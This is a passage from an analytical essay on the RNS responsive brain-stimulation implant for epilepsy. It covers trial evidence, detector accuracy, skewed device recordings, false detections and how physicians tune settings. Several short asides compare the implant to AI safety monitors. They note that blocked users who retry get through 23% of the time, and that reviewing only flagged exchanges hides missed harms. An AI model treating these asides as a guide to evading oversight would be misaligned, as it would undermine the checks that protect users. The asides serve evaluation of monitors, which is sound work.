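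NAUTILUS met its safety goal. Six patients (6.9%) had a serious device-related event within 84 days, far below the 25% ceiling. By 18 months the median reduction in convulsive seizures was 76.8%, but this reduction is relative to patients' own earlier rates.

NeuroPace (2025) announced its application for FDA approval to treat this form of epilepsy on 17 December 2025. After the FDA declined to approve it in July 2026, NeuroPace (2026) said it would supply more data and context about the patients in the trial. The company also highlighted a 100% median reduction in convulsive seizures at 24 months, which means at least half of the patients counted had none in the period measured. That figure covers only patients with usable follow-up who had received stimulation for 23 of the 24 months. NeuroPace (2026) was preparing for another meeting with the FDA when it published its second-quarter results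 in August.

### The effect of timing

A sham trial measures the combined effect of giving current and giving it at particular moments. Let $N_0$ be a patient's monthly seizures without stimulation, $N_t$ the number when detections trigger the bursts, and $N_r$ the number when the patient gets the same bursts at random times. Then

$$N_0 - N_t = (N_0 - N_r) + (N_r - N_t)$$

The pivotal trial estimated only the left-hand side, which is about 25 − 19 = 6 seizures a month for the patient who starts with 30. The sham results are equally consistent with two cases. Random bursts might also bring the number down to 19, in which case the detector adds nothing, or they might leave it at 25, in which case the whole benefit depends on timing.

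Testing this would require a third group. Researchers could record when a patient's detector fires and then deliver the same number of bursts a few minutes too early or too late, which would preserve any daily rhythm in the dose. The contrast would be strong because, at 1,000 randomly timed bursts a day, only about 5% of seizures would receive one within their first 4.5 seconds.

Some evidence suggests that stimulation can work without a detector. Deep brain stimulation usually runs on preset settings, and the ESTEL trial tested it in the same thalamic nucleus as NAUTILUS, in young adults with a severe epilepsy called Lennox–Gastaut syndrome. *Perils and progress in epilepsy surgery utilization* reports that half of the stimulated patients recorded at least 50% fewer seizures in their diaries, and that the effect on electrographic seizures was clearer. Because the patients and devices differed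 so much from those in NAUTILUS, the two trials can't show which method is better.

*Neocortical electrical stimulation for epilepsy* compares open-loop and responsive stimulation on the brain's surface. It found 20 published cases of open-loop stimulation with an implant, in which seizures fell by more than 90% on average. That is a much larger reduction than in the RNS trials, but doctors are more likely to publish a case report when a treatment has worked, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of timing from the selection of patients.

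A controlled comparison is feasible, at least in animals. *Seizure Suppression Efficacy of Closed-Loop Versus Open-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation* (Salam, Perez Velazquez and Genov, 2016) compared the two kinds of stimulation in rats with spontaneous seizures, using one programmable device for both. Experiments in rats can show that timing can matter, but patients would need their own trial because their seizures have different causes and the benefit of stimulation may build up over months.

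Research on chronic pain has come closer to isolating the benefit of closed-loop control. Sun and Morrell describe a trial of 79 patients with a spinal-cord stimulator that senses body position. Each patient spent six weeks with automatic adjustment and six weeks adjusting the current by hand, in random order. With automatic adjustment, 86.5% had better pain relief without losing convenience, or more convenience without losing pain relief. Everyone had stimulation throughout, so the difference came from how the current was adjusted. However, the patients knew which setting they had, and they judged both outcomes themselves.

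### Why an accurate detector is not enough

The FDA's file on the RNS System contains separate evidence about the detector. According to Innolitics, researchers measured the algorithm's sensitivity and false-positive rate on stored recordings from 11 patients at Emory University. Even excellent results could not have replaced the trial in 191 patients, because accurate detection doesn't help patients if the burst of stimulation it triggers has no effect. And if bursts work equally well at any time, a poor detector could help patients as much as a good one.

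For an AI monitor that steers a model, high recall likewise shows that the probe detects harmful activity, but not that changing the activations makes the output safer. A good test would compare three versions of the system: one that never steers, one that steers when the probe fires, and one that steers equally often at random. If random steering reduced harmful answers just as much, the probe would add nothing, and the developers would have to ask whether steering was making the model worse at everything.

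Refusals have a more direct effect because the user gets no answer, but the user can try again. If a monitor blocks 95% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, 23% of users who make five attempts will get through at least once. To find out whether refusals reduce misuse, a developer would have to follow users across attempts and treat each user as the unit of analysis. Requests from one user are related, like seizures in one patient, and counting them as independent could produce a misleadingly small p-value, as it did in the pivotal trial's original model.

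## What device recordings show about delays and false detections

The sham-controlled trials counted seizures, so they could not show what the detector contributed to the result. The implant's logs record when it fired and, for a small share of detections, the brain activity at the time. Sisterson, Wozny and colleagues (2020), in *A Rational Approach to Understanding and Evaluating Responsive Neurostimulation*, audited the logs of 12 patients at the University of Pittsburgh.

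### Detections and delays in 12 patients

The patients had received responsive stimulation for an average of 21.5 months, and their implants had transmitted 14,394 recordings. One neurophysiologist read them all, and the team counted 4,827 seizure-like patterns. The team did not call these patterns seizures because confirming a seizure requires evidence about the patient that the implant does not collect. Physicians had changed the implants' settings every few months, so the team separately analysed each of the 71 periods in which the settings stayed constant.

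The implants logged an average of 39.5 events an hour, or about 950 a day, counting detections, magnet swipes and moments when the signal was too large for the amplifier. The median was lower, at 26.6 an hour, because a few implants logged far more events than the rest. Before surgery, the patients had reported an average of about 60 seizures a month, or two a day. At that rate, there would be hundreds of detections for every seizure.

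On average, the detectors caught 68.1% of the seizure-like patterns (their recall) and correctly classed 84.6% of the recordings without such a pattern as negative (their specificity). Both measures varied widely between settings, with recall ranging from 0% to 100% and specificity from 34.5% to 100%.

The team calculated the 84.6% specificity from stored recordings, and only a few recordings survive from a day with hundreds of detections. The figure is therefore consistent with 950 events a day in people who have two seizures, but it can't be converted into false alarms per hour. The daily count is a better guide to how often the implant stimulates a brain that isn't having a seizure.

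Sisterson and colleagues measured the delay from the start of the seizure-like pattern, as the neurophysiologist marked it, to the first detection. Across periods of constant settings, the average detection came between 1.1 seconds before the start and 6.1 seconds after it. At the slowest settings, the average delay exceeded the 4.5-second limit that Lesser found when he stopped discharges during brain mapping. Actual performance is probably somewhat worse than these averages suggest, because missed seizures have no delay to measure and the team had to leave out recordings that began with an episode already under way.

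### Why the stored recordings mislead

The implant in this study could hold only about four 90-second recordings at a time, and new ones overwrote the oldest. At 39.5 events an hour, saving every event would fill that space in about six minutes, but most patients collected their data about once a day. The recordings that reached the physician covered a mean of 3.0% of events in each period, and a median of 0.6%.

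These few recordings are also a skewed sample. The device keeps the most recent recordings, so a patient who collects data every evening may send mostly evening activity, even if the seizures come before dawn. Physicians can reserve storage slots for particular triggers, such as magnet swipes or one of the detection patterns. A third of the stored recordings contained a seizure-like pattern. If a third of all events did, the average patient would have more than 300 such events a day.

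To correct for part of this, the team used the device's daily counts, which are much more complete than its recordings. They calculated how often each detection pattern was right in the stored recordings, separately for short and long episodes, and then weighted each result by how often that pattern had fired. Suppose pattern A is right in 70% of its recordings and pattern B in all of them, and each supplies half of the stored recordings. The detector then appears to be 85% accurate. If the daily counts show that A produced 90% of the detections, the weighted accuracy is 73%.

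The weighting changed all three of the team's measures:

| Mean over programming periods | Stored recordings alone | Weighted by the daily counts |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 51.5% | 68.1% |
| Specificity | 93.2% | 84.6% |
| Accuracy | 90.0% | 85.1% |

Judged by the recordings alone, the detectors in this group looked worse at catching seizures and better at ignoring everything else than they were. The size and direction of the error varied from one period to the next, so a physician can't apply a fixed correction. Sisterson and colleagues warn that someone who relies on the recordings may retune a detector that works well or leave a poor one alone. Using only the recordings hardly changed the estimated delays.

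The weighted recall is still unreliable. In the unweighted data, the middle half of the recall values lay between 48.7% and 50.1%. That range is strangely narrow for 71 different settings, and it looks more like a result of the scoring method than of the detectors' performance. Weighting also can't account for a seizure that triggered no detection and left no recording. The team looked for missed seizures in recordings made at scheduled times, but a few 90-second samples will rarely coincide with a seizure.

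Patients' own reports don't supply the missing information. In the team's survey, most patients said they seldom used the magnet to mark a seizure, and many kept their diaries irregularly. Monthly counts of seizure-like patterns tended to rise with the number of seizures reported (a correlation of 0.61, p = 0.06), but this is weak evidence because there were so few patients.

An AI company that reviews only the exchanges its monitor has flagged faces the same difficulty. It can estimate how many alarms were false, but it learns almost nothing about the harmful exchanges that raised no alarm. It would need to review a random sample of unflagged exchanges to learn about those, and the sample would have to be large if harmful ones are rare.

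The newer model of the implant has twice the storage. That would stretch the six minutes to twelve.

### Stimulation that comes before the seizure

In three of the 71 periods, the average delay was negative, so the implant typically detected something and stimulated before the seizure-like pattern began. Sisterson and colleagues suggest that stimulating in response to a false detection may sometimes provoke the pattern. This is plausible because the current used in brain mapping can also provoke such patterns. NeuroPace tells physicians to change the stimulation settings if recordings show such discharges after a burst of stimulation.

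The negative delays may simply mean that the detector responded to an early change that the expert marking the onset overlooked. The three averages were 0.3, 0.6 and 1.1 seconds before the marked onset, and experts who mark the same seizure can disagree by several seconds.

Even if some bursts do provoke these patterns, the patient may not be worse off. The team points out that a seizure-like pattern need not cause symptoms, and speculates that setting off small events early could be part of how the treatment changes a patient's seizures. The recordings can't show whether the bursts provoke the patterns, because the implant stimulates after nearly every detection, leaving few unstimulated detections for comparison. A physician could program the device to skip a random tenth of its bursts, then compare how often seizure-like patterns followed delivered and skipped bursts.

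### What a false detection costs the patient

Sun and Morrell's view that false positives are "not relevant" is easiest to accept if each burst does the patient almost no harm. The usual 600 to 2,000 stimulations a day add up to less than five minutes of current, so if the patient can't feel them, an extra thousand may not matter.

This view is mostly right about battery life, because extra bursts use little charge except in the patients who get the most stimulation.

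The daily limit is a bigger problem. Physicians in Pittsburgh set it at between 1,000 and 4,000 stimulations. Once the implant reaches the limit, it stops treating anything it detects, including seizures. The patients reached the limit on 5.6% of treatment days, and one patient reached it on 27.9%. At the study's highest event rate, 244.5 an hour, and its average of 1.1 stimulations per episode, an implant limited to 2,000 stimulations would reach that limit in about seven and a half hours. False detections can therefore cause missed treatment later the same day, so they matter even if the manufacturer is right about how the device works.

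The dose also varied between patients, and after eight and a half months some had received more than ten times as much charge as others. This was partly because their epilepsy was more active and partly because their physician had chosen a more sensitive detector, so comparing good and poor responders can't easily separate these two causes.

Some patients feel the bursts. In *Patient Perception of Responsive Neurostimulation System (RNS) Stimulation*, Oliger, Kellogg and colleagues (2021) reviewed all 48 patients with the implant at one Oregon hospital and found four with symptoms. Two had brief eyelid twitching while a physician was adjusting the device. A third had pauses in speech for several months, until detailed testing identified the electrode contacts responsible. The fourth heard beeps in time with the stimulation, and the beeps persisted. With 48 patients, the true rate could plausibly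 be anywhere from about 2% to 20%.

*RNS Modification to Eliminate Stimulation-Triggered Symptoms* (Drees, Brown and colleagues, University of Colorado, 2019) describes a woman who felt nausea and warmth above her eyebrows, and a man whose right thigh twitched when the current exceeded 1 milliamp. Their physicians stopped the symptoms by lowering the pulse frequency and shortening each pulse, and by changing the path of the current or switching off two contacts. In another patient, the surgeon tested three leads during the operation, found that one moved her right hand, and connected the other two.

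*Concurrent brain-responsive and vagus nerve stimulation for treatment of drug-resistant focal epilepsy* covers 64 patients who had both the RNS System and a vagus nerve stimulator. One had trouble understanding language because of RNS stimulation from leads over Wernicke's area, a region involved in comprehension. The problem went away after physicians changed the current and its path so that the patient no longer noticed the bursts.

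The stimulation settings caused the symptoms in all these cases, but the detector determines how often the patient has them. If every burst caused a twitch or a beep, a patient with 950 detections a day would have one about every 90 seconds. Physicians can usually remove such symptoms by reprogramming the device, but the Oregon patient's beeps persisted, so NeuroPace's advertised claim that the RNS System has "no chronic stimulation side effects" is too strong.

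NeuroPace warns that security gates, like tag readers, can trigger stimulation, and that a sensitive detector may even respond to the radio link used to collect the implant's data. *Triggered by Trimming* (Shrestha, Singla and colleagues, 2025) describes a man whose face went into spasm when hair clippers passed over his implant, and also when he used the data-collection wand. Stimulating through one lead reproduced the spasms, and switching off a single contact ended them. It is reasonable to suspect that interference from the clippers set off the detector, but nobody has shown that it did.

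A false detection can also mislead the physician. *Cervical radiofrequency ablation artifact* describes a patient who reported no seizures and whose implant had logged only one long episode in three years. The episode was electrical noise from a procedure on the patient's neck, but it looked like a seizure and triggered five stimulations. The stimulations probably did no harm, but mistaking the episode for a seizure could have led to an unnecessary change of treatment.

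### Devices with costlier false alarms

Vagus nerve stimulation sends current to a nerve in the neck, usually on a fixed schedule such as 30 seconds on and five minutes off. Newer models also stimulate when the patient's heart rate jumps, as it often does in a seizure. According to *Responsive Vagus Nerve Stimulation for Drug Resistant Epilepsy*, the device compares the heart rate over the last 10 seconds with the rate over the previous five minutes. The RNS System similarly compares line length over a short window with line length over a longer one.

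The physician can choose how large a jump triggers stimulation. A trial registry entry reproduced by trials.co lists six settings, from 20% to 70%. *Ictal autonomic changes as a tool for seizure detection* describes a study of 16 adults in which the 20% setting detected 59.3% of seizures and raised 7.2 false alarms an hour. Higher settings raised fewer false alarms but detected fewer seizures. A single patient on the 50% setting did better, with 11 of 12 seizures detected and 1.88 false alarms an hour, but only 8% of the alarms corresponded to seizures.

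Raising the threshold is not an option for everyone. According to *Vagus Nerve Stimulation Therapy for Drug-Resistant Epilepsy in Children*, the heart rate rises by more than 50% in only about 15% of seizures, and heart-rate detection is unsuitable for people who have some heart rhythm disorders or take beta blockers, which limit the heart rate.

These false alarms are far fewer than the RNS System's detections, but each one can lead to more stimulation. If each triggers a minute of stimulation, 7.2 an hour would add about seven minutes every hour, whereas the RNS System delivers less than five minutes a day. Patients also notice the stimulation. In the study of people with both devices, 19 of 64 reported side effects from vagus nerve stimulation, most often a change of voice. The manufacturer limits the total dose. *Evolution of the Vagus Nerve Stimulation (VNS) Therapy System Technology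 for Drug-Resistant* describes a 30-second block on new triggers after stimulation and an enforced rest as long as the triggered burst. The device does not respond automatically to a seizure that starts during the rest.

Heart rate is also a slow signal. *Seizure Detection Devices* cites recordings of 78 seizures in which heart rate rose an average of 21.6 to 23.7 seconds after the seizure began in the brain. That delay is several times the longest average delay in the Pittsburgh study, although the rise came before visible symptoms in 56 of the 78 seizures.

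It is doubtful that such late stimulation stops seizures. In two studies, the heart-rate feature triggered stimulation during 48 of 155 seizures, and 29 of those 48 ended while the current was on. But seizures also end by themselves, so without a control group this is weak evidence that stimulation ended them. Sun and Morrell describe an earlier trial in which patients or carers used a magnet to trigger extra stimulation. The patients or carers reported that it ended 21.3% of seizures, compared with 11.9% reported in the control group, whose magnets triggered nothing (p = 0.08). *Termination of seizures by ictal transcranial focal cortex stimulation* reports that in a trial of heart-rate-triggered stimulation, the current did not stop seizures from becoming convulsions or shorten seizures with objective signs.

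A seizure-warning system delivers no current, so its value depends on whether the patient trusts it. In a study published in 2013, Cook and colleagues tested such a system in 15 people in Australia. Electrodes on the brain's surface sent signals to a unit in the chest, and a handheld device showed whether the risk of a seizure was high, moderate or low. The algorithm met the criteria for switching on the warnings in 11 of the 15 patients, with estimated recall from 65% to 100%. Recall alone is a poor measure here, because a warning light that is on 30% of the time will be on for about 30% of seizures by chance. A false warning may make someone cancel a trip or avoid a bath, and a patient who gets too many will learn to ignore the light. Four months after implantation, the researchers found no significant change in their measures of clinical benefit.

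The MADIT-RIT trial, which Moss and colleagues published in 2012, is a rare randomised test of waiting longer before acting. It studied implanted defibrillators, which give a painful shock or a burst of rapid pacing when they detect a dangerous heart rhythm. The 1,500 patients each received one of three programs. The conventional program waited 2.5 seconds at heart rates from 170 to 199 beats a minute and one second at higher rates. A second waited 60 seconds in the lower range and 12 seconds from 200 to 249, and a third ignored rates below 200. Both alternatives cut the risk of a first inappropriate treatment by more than three quarters. Deaths also fell, by 55% with the higher threshold and by 44% with the longer delays, though the second result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). Many fast rhythms stop on their own or were never dangerous, so a quick response treated people who didn't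 need it. The result doesn't transfer directly to the RNS System, whose bursts are far milder, but it shows that a faster detector can be worse for the patient when the treatment itself does harm.

### Whether the implant works by stopping seizures

Engineers modeled the RNS System on the defibrillator, intending it to stop a seizure as it starts. Rao and Rolston (2023), in *Unearthing the mechanisms of responsive neurostimulation for epilepsy*, argue that this is probably not its main effect. A defibrillator works immediately, whereas RNS patients tend to improve over years. Clear examples of a burst of stimulation ending a seizure are uncommon in the recordings. Deep brain stimulation delivered on a fixed schedule, regardless of brain activity, produces broadly similar results. The slow improvement is the weakest of these arguments, because long-term follow-up had no control group and patients'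 drugs changed during that time.

In *Association of Closed-Loop Brain Stimulation Neurophysiological Features With Seizure Control Among Patients*, Kokkinos, Sisterson and colleagues (2019) looked for direct and indirect effects of stimulation in 11 patients. Direct effects appeared within five seconds of a burst, for example when a seizure-like pattern stopped. According to *Responsive Neurostimulation for Seizure Control*, indirect effects appeared at least 27 seconds after one burst and 11 seconds before the next. They included seizure-like patterns that broke into fragments, changed in length or died out without stimulation.

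Patients with direct effects were no more likely to have improved (odds ratio 0.67), but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.06 to 7.35, so their odds of improvement could have been far lower or about seven times as high as those of other patients. Indirect effects were associated with improvement (p = 0.02). Their odds ratio was infinite, which happens when one of the four groups in the comparison is empty, and its confidence interval covered every possible value.

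The reasoning may also be circular, because a patient whose seizures are becoming shorter and more fragmented is already improving. The indirect effects may therefore be signs of recovery and offer little evidence of its cause. An earlier conference abstract, *Modulation of Electrographic Ictal Patterns Predicts Extent of Seizure Control in Closed-Loop* (Kokkinos, Sisterson and colleagues, 2018), gives the same totals of recordings and seizure-like patterns as the Pittsburgh audit. The two projects evidently share most of their data, including the skewed sample of stored recordings.

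In a larger study of 40 patients at the University of Utah, Anderson, Charlebois and colleagues examined when stimulation helps most. They hypothesized that stimulation gradually rewires the brain's networks, and that it does so best when abnormal activity isn't interfering. The study appeared in 2022 as a preprint, *Closed-loop neurostimulation for epilepsy leads to improved outcomes when stimulation episodes are*, and *Brain* published a revised version in 2024.

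The team sorted days into high and low risk by counting long episodes, which are detections that persist and often correspond to seizures. They smoothed each day's count by giving it a weight of one half and the counts from the days before and after a weight of one quarter each. A day was low-risk if the result was no higher than the average for the previous week. For example, with counts of 2, 6 and 2 on three successive days, the middle day scores 4 and is low-risk if the previous week averaged 5.

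Patients who received a larger share of their stimulation on low-risk days during the first 90 days of treatment later had a greater reduction in seizures (p = 0.003). Most patients received disproportionately more stimulation on high-risk days, as expected from a device that responds to abnormal activity. Patients who received the most high-risk stimulation relative to their number of seizures did worse.

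Anderson and colleagues say that their study does not show causation, and their definition of risk makes causation even harder to infer. If a patient's long episodes are declining for any reason, each day will tend to fall below the previous week's average and count as low-risk. If a patient has no long episodes, every day counts as low-risk because the daily count never exceeds the previous week's average of zero. Early improvement would therefore produce more low-risk stimulation even if the timing of the bursts made no difference. The title of the published version, *Closed-loop stimulation in periods with less epileptiform activity drives improved epilepsy outcomes*, claims more than the data support. A commentary later in 2024, *The Best Things Happen When You Least Expect Them*, more cautiously describes low-risk stimulation as "associated with" better long-term results.

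Later work complicates the idea but doesn't refute it. *State-dependent effects of responsive neurostimulation depend on seizure localization* raises the possibility that settings which reduce seizures in a high-risk state could, in a low-risk state, push the brain back towards high risk. *Interictal short-term high-frequency cortical stimulation modulates epileptogenic zone and distributed network* tested stimulation between seizures and did not find the lasting network changes that earlier studies had reported, though the stimulation was brief and the patients' electrodes were in different places.

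Animal work suggests that precise timing may still matter when stimulation targets the brief discharges between seizures rather than the seizures themselves. In *Closed-loop electrical stimulation prevents focal epilepsy progression and long-term memory impairment*, Ferrero, Hassan and colleagues (2025) stimulated rodents' brains in response to these discharges. If the detector were judged only on seizures, each of those triggers would count as a false alarm.

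Rao and Rolston propose a direct test in patients. Researchers would set the detector to respond to patterns that do not occur at the start of seizures, and see whether patients still improve. The device would no longer count seizures, so the researchers would need another way to measure the result.

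## Fitting the detector to the patient and keeping it fitted

Rao and Rolston's proposed test would undo work that often takes physicians months. In ordinary care, physicians fit the detector to the patient's own seizures, then try to keep it fitted as the patient's drugs, brain and seizures change.

### The first settings

Fitting starts before the implant is in place. As Sisterson and colleagues describe, the Pittsburgh team first put temporary electrodes into each patient's brain to find where the seizures began. Surgeons then aimed the permanent leads at those places. The implant then recorded for about a month without stimulating. The team asked the patient or a carer to keep a diary of when seizures happened, how long they lasted and what they looked like.

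Next, the physician chooses a pattern for the device to detect. With SimpleStart, a feature of NeuroPace's programming software, the physician selects one recorded seizure and the software works out a first set of detection settings from it (Merk, Köhler and colleagues, 2023, *Invasive neurophysiology and whole brain connectomics for neural decoding in patients*).

The Pittsburgh team turned stimulation on once it agreed that the detector seemed accurate enough, which took a median of 37 days (range 8 to 90). *Dataset of chronic intracranial EEG of epilepsy patients via responsive neurostimulation system* (Feng, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar delay, averaging 31.5 days, in Hangzhou, China, where eight patients received a different responsive implant, Epilecure.

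The physician has few seizures to work with in a month. Before surgery, patients in a recent RNS study had a median of six disabling seizures a month, according to *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*. If seizures fell by nearly a third in the first month after surgery, as they did in the pivotal trial, the physician would have about four. A detector with a true recall of only 70% would catch all four about a quarter of the time, and would then look perfect. Seizures without symptoms provide more examples, though the implant overwrites most of its recordings.

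The first settings are therefore provisional. The Pittsburgh team reviewed each patient about once a month and changed the settings every few months. It mainly looked at the number of detections a day, the number of long episodes, and how often the signal was too large for the amplifier. Physicians most often set the minimum length of a long episode at 20 to 30 seconds. In Hangzhou, physicians based their adjustments on the previous two weeks of seizure activity. *Responsive Neurostimulation of the Thalamus for the Treatment of Refractory Epilepsy* describes follow-up visits at intervals of about one and three months. The team in that study also calculated what share of the stimulations were responses to seizures.

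Sometimes changing the settings isn't enough. In one Pittsburgh patient, the recordings showed that seizures began mainly on one side of the brain, and surgeons removed tissue and repositioned the electrodes.

### How long it takes to reach stable settings

*Accuracy and Workflow Improvements for Responsive Neurostimulation Hippocampal Depth Electrode Placement* (Karas, Giridharan and colleagues, 2020) gives the shortest estimate of how long fitting takes. In ten Houston patients, detection became stable after a median of 1.9 months, with a range of 0.6 to 9.6. In *Early detection rate changes from a brain-responsive neurostimulation system predict efficacy* (2020), Quraishi, Mercier and colleagues say that in their experience clinicians usually settle on detection settings within a year and rarely change them after that. *Antiepileptic drug optimization using ambulatory electrocorticographic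 data from an implanted brain‐responsive neurostimulator* (Tjong and Peng, 2020) describes a man whose physicians spent two years on active programming. Merk and colleagues are the most pessimistic, writing that finding the best settings takes "months or years, if ever".

These estimates conflict less than they seem, because they measure different things. Karas and Quraishi wrote about the detector, whereas the two years in Tjong and Peng's case also included adjustments to the current. Sisterson's team counted changes to either the detector or the current, so a patient's settings could change several times in a year without anyone adjusting the detector. Merk's statement is about the best settings, and physicians may stop looking for those after two months without ever finding them.

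*The Neurostimulationist will see you now* describes the current approach to choosing settings as relying primarily on trial and error, so settings may remain stable only because the physician does not know what else to try.

According to *Clinical trials of surgical neuromodulation therapies for epilepsy*, physicians initially set the RNS System to stop seizures from spreading, but more recently have tended to set it to respond to fast activity between seizures and stimulate often. A detector that fires 1,000 times a day might suit the newer approach, though it would be badly fitted for stopping seizures from spreading.

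### Attempts to automate the choice

Merk and colleagues tested whether software could find better settings than physicians had. An epileptologist marked the seizures in more than 100 hours of stored RNS recordings from nine patients, an average of 637 recordings each. The team then simulated the device's bandpass detector and searched through combinations of three settings: whether a rise or a fall in the signal's power should count, how large the change had to be, and how long it had to last.

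The search looked for the combination with the highest *F1 score*, which combines recall $r$ with precision $p$, the share of detections that are correct:

$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p+r}$$

The physicians' settings averaged 0.41 and the new settings 0.92. If recall were 90% in both cases, precision would have risen from about 27% to 94%. The team reports that the gain came mainly from fewer false positives and that the true-positive rate stayed about the same.

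The improvement is probably much smaller in practice. The team chose and scored the settings on the same recordings, so some of the gain could reflect quirks of those recordings. This may not be a large problem with only three settings and hundreds of recordings per patient. Two other problems matter more. The stored recordings over-represent seizures, which inflates precision. The team's search also left out the earlier or briefer activity that physicians often target, so a low F1 score does not show that the physicians chose badly.

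Merk and colleagues call the result a proof of concept that needs prospective trials. A stricter test on existing data would be to choose the settings using a patient's first few months of recordings and score them on later ones.

Other tools learn from many patients at once. *SeizureID(TM)* (Afzal, Desai and colleagues, 2025) describes a NeuroPace model that sorts recordings into seizures and non-seizures. The team had 136,878 recordings from 113 patients, and used 72 patients for training, 18 for tuning and 23 for testing. Software grouped similar channels, and a NeuroPace employee labelled the centre of each group by hand. Every other recording in the group got the same label.

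The model agreed with these labels 96.7% of the time in the 23 test patients. This is a weak check, because the labels came partly from software. The team therefore asked three epileptologists to label 1,000 recordings from another 100 patients, and the model was 96% accurate on channels where all three agreed. Testing on new patients makes this much better evidence that the model works beyond the people it learned from. But the 96% figure excludes the disputed channels, where a physician would most want help.

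In May 2026, NeuroPace (2026) announced that the FDA had approved ECoG Assistant, a tool for reviewing recordings. NeuroPace developed it on 124,450 long-episode recordings labelled by epileptologists. NeuroPace's *AI ECoG Assistant* reports 93% recall against the consensus of three epileptologists but gives no false-positive rate, without which the recall means little. Physicians still have to choose the settings, but ECoG Assistant could help them choose better ones by counting likely seizures over months and showing what time of day they occurred.

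How much a detector gains from individual fitting depends partly on how much data the patient can supply. Merk's team also built decoders that recognise movement from brain signals, and tested them in a new patient in Berlin. A decoder trained on other patients had a balanced accuracy (the average of recall and specificity) of 0.71, and one trained on nine minutes of the patient's own data had 0.67. Both detected 97% of movements. This result from one patient suggests that other people's data can make up for a short individual record. The nine minutes contained 45 movements, far more than the handful of seizures a physician may get in a month.

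### Why detection counts change

Physicians often judge an implant by its daily counts, but a count depends on the detector as well as the brain. If $E$ is the number of real events a day, $r$ the recall and $F$ the number of false detections, the device logs

$$C = rE + F$$

Suppose a patient has 10 events a day, and the detector catches 8 of them and fires falsely 190 times, for a count of 198. The physician then raises the threshold, so that the detector catches 7 events and fires falsely 90 times. The count falls by about half, to 97, although the patient still has 10 events a day. For the same reason, an AI company that retrains a probe and then gets half as many alarms can't conclude that misuse has halved.

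Researchers can avoid this mistake by comparing only periods with the same settings. Karas and colleagues started their outcome measurements after detection had stabilised. *State-dependent effects of responsive neurostimulation depend on seizure localization* used 300 periods of stable programming, but only 81 of the 256 patients in the clinical trials met its entry criteria. Even with constant settings, the counts can change for several reasons.

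Tissue around the electrodes heals and scars after surgery, which can change the strength of the signal they record. A line-length threshold set relative to background would adjust to a weaker signal, but a bandpass detector with a fixed minimum amplitude could stop detecting seizures. Feng and colleagues tracked the signal's power in five frequency bands to look for slow drift, but their recordings begin when stimulation does, about a month after surgery. The recordings therefore don't cover the first weeks of healing, and the effects of later healing can't be separated from those of stimulation.

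Quraishi and colleagues measured how quickly a new drug changes the counts. At Yale, 20 patients had started 61 new drugs since receiving the implant, but only 22 of these trials were usable because the others coincided with changes to the settings or to other drugs, or ended early because of side effects. In the first week, long episodes fell to an average of 0.47 times their previous rate with drugs that later proved effective, and rose to 1.5 times with drugs that did not. The clinicians whose notes determined which drugs were effective could see the implant's data, so their judgments were not fully independent of the counts.

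The team then examined 337 drug trials in 152 patients from NeuroPace's long-term study, requiring stable detection settings for three months on either side. Here a drug counted as effective if the patient's diary showed at least 50% fewer seizures after three months. Only 29% of the trials met that standard, so an early sign is useful only if it does better than this starting rate:

| Change in the first one to two weeks | What it predicted | How often it was right | Rate without the sign |
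|---|---|---|---|
| All detections fell by at least 50% | Drug works | 67% | 29% |
| Long episodes fell by at least 84% | Drug works | 48% | 29% |
| No long episodes in the first week | Drug works | 34% | 29% |
| Long episodes fell by less than 25%, or rose | Drug does not work | More than 80% | 71% |

The third sign was right in all five cases at Yale but almost useless in the larger group. The first sign is much more helpful, and it shows that within two weeks a drug can substantially change how often a detector with unchanged settings fires.

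**Daily and multi-day rhythms.** Seizure risk also rises and falls without any change in treatment. Feng and colleagues note that RNS recordings have revealed cycles lasting many days, citing *Multi-day rhythms modulate seizure risk in epilepsy* (Baud and colleagues, 2018). Such a cycle can be mistaken for a drug's effect. Quraishi's team describes a patient whose long episodes rose by 65% in the week after starting a new drug, but thought the patient's usual cycle was the likely cause.

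Suppose a patient's detections follow a smooth 28-day cycle between 50 and 150 a day. They average 132 a day over the two weeks around the peak and 68 over the next two weeks. If a physician changed a setting between those two periods, the change would appear to have cut detections by 48% even if it had no effect. Comparing whole cycles would avoid this error, but the physician would have to wait at least four weeks to judge each change.

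**The course of the disease.** Epilepsy can improve or worsen over the years, and researchers cannot observe its natural course when all their patients are being treated. The nearest comparison comes from patients whose main treatment was a change of drugs. Christopher Anderson's *RNS—It Never Gets Old* (2022) cites two such studies of drug-resistant epilepsy. One found remissions of at least a year in 18% of patients by five years, and the other in 33.4% by seven years. Most of these patients later relapsed. Clinicians who fitted a detector during a remission would have few seizures to work from. If they fitted it before a remission, it might record a drop in seizures that the implant did not cause.

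Stimulation itself may change the signal that a detector is fitted to. One of Feng's patients had a prominent rhythm of about 20 cycles a second when stimulation began, but it had weakened six months later. A detector set to that rhythm would probably fire less often, whether or not the patient had fewer seizures. This is a single example, and the team recorded only two channels and selected the day with the most detections from each session. In another patient, the team compared the signal before and after bursts, both at the start of treatment and at six months. None of the differences remained significant after correction for testing several frequency bands.

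Merk's movement decoders provide more direct evidence that stimulation can interfere with detection. Continuous deep brain stimulation made decoding significantly worse in some of the six people with Parkinson's disease but not in others. Decoders trained separately for stimulation on and off did better than those trained on only one condition. Continuous stimulation may disturb a signal more than the RNS System's brief bursts do. Still, physicians choose the first RNS settings using data from a month without stimulation, so it would make sense to recheck those settings soon after stimulation begins.

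### Nine years of follow-up

The longest follow-up of the RNS System combined patients from the feasibility study and the pivotal trial. Nair and colleagues report that 230 of the 256 people with implants enrolled in the long-term study, and 162 completed nine years. The median reduction in seizures was 58% after three years and 75% after nine. By then, seizures had fallen by at least half in 73% of patients, and 21% had been seizure-free for the previous six months.

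For a patient at the median who started with 10 seizures a month, these figures mean about four a month after three years and two or three after nine. This is a substantial improvement for people who had lived with epilepsy for an average of nearly 20 years. Quality of life improved much less. The overall score was 3.2 points above its starting level after one year and 1.9 points above it after nine, on a scale where the standard deviation is usually 10. The gain was still statistically significant, but it did not grow as seizures became less frequent.

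Keeping the implant running also required repeat surgery. The main model's battery lasted a median of 3.5 years, and each operation to implant, replace or revise the device carried a 4.1% risk of infection. Over three operations, the combined risk is about 12%, close to the 12.1% of patients who had a serious infection at the implant site during the study.

Sixteen patients died, six of them from definite or probable sudden unexplained death in epilepsy. The rate of these sudden deaths was 2.8 per 1,000 patient-years of stimulation, compared with 6.9 in the placebo groups of earlier drug trials. The lower rate is encouraging, but the patients in those trials may have differed from these in other ways that affect the risk.

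### Patients who left the study

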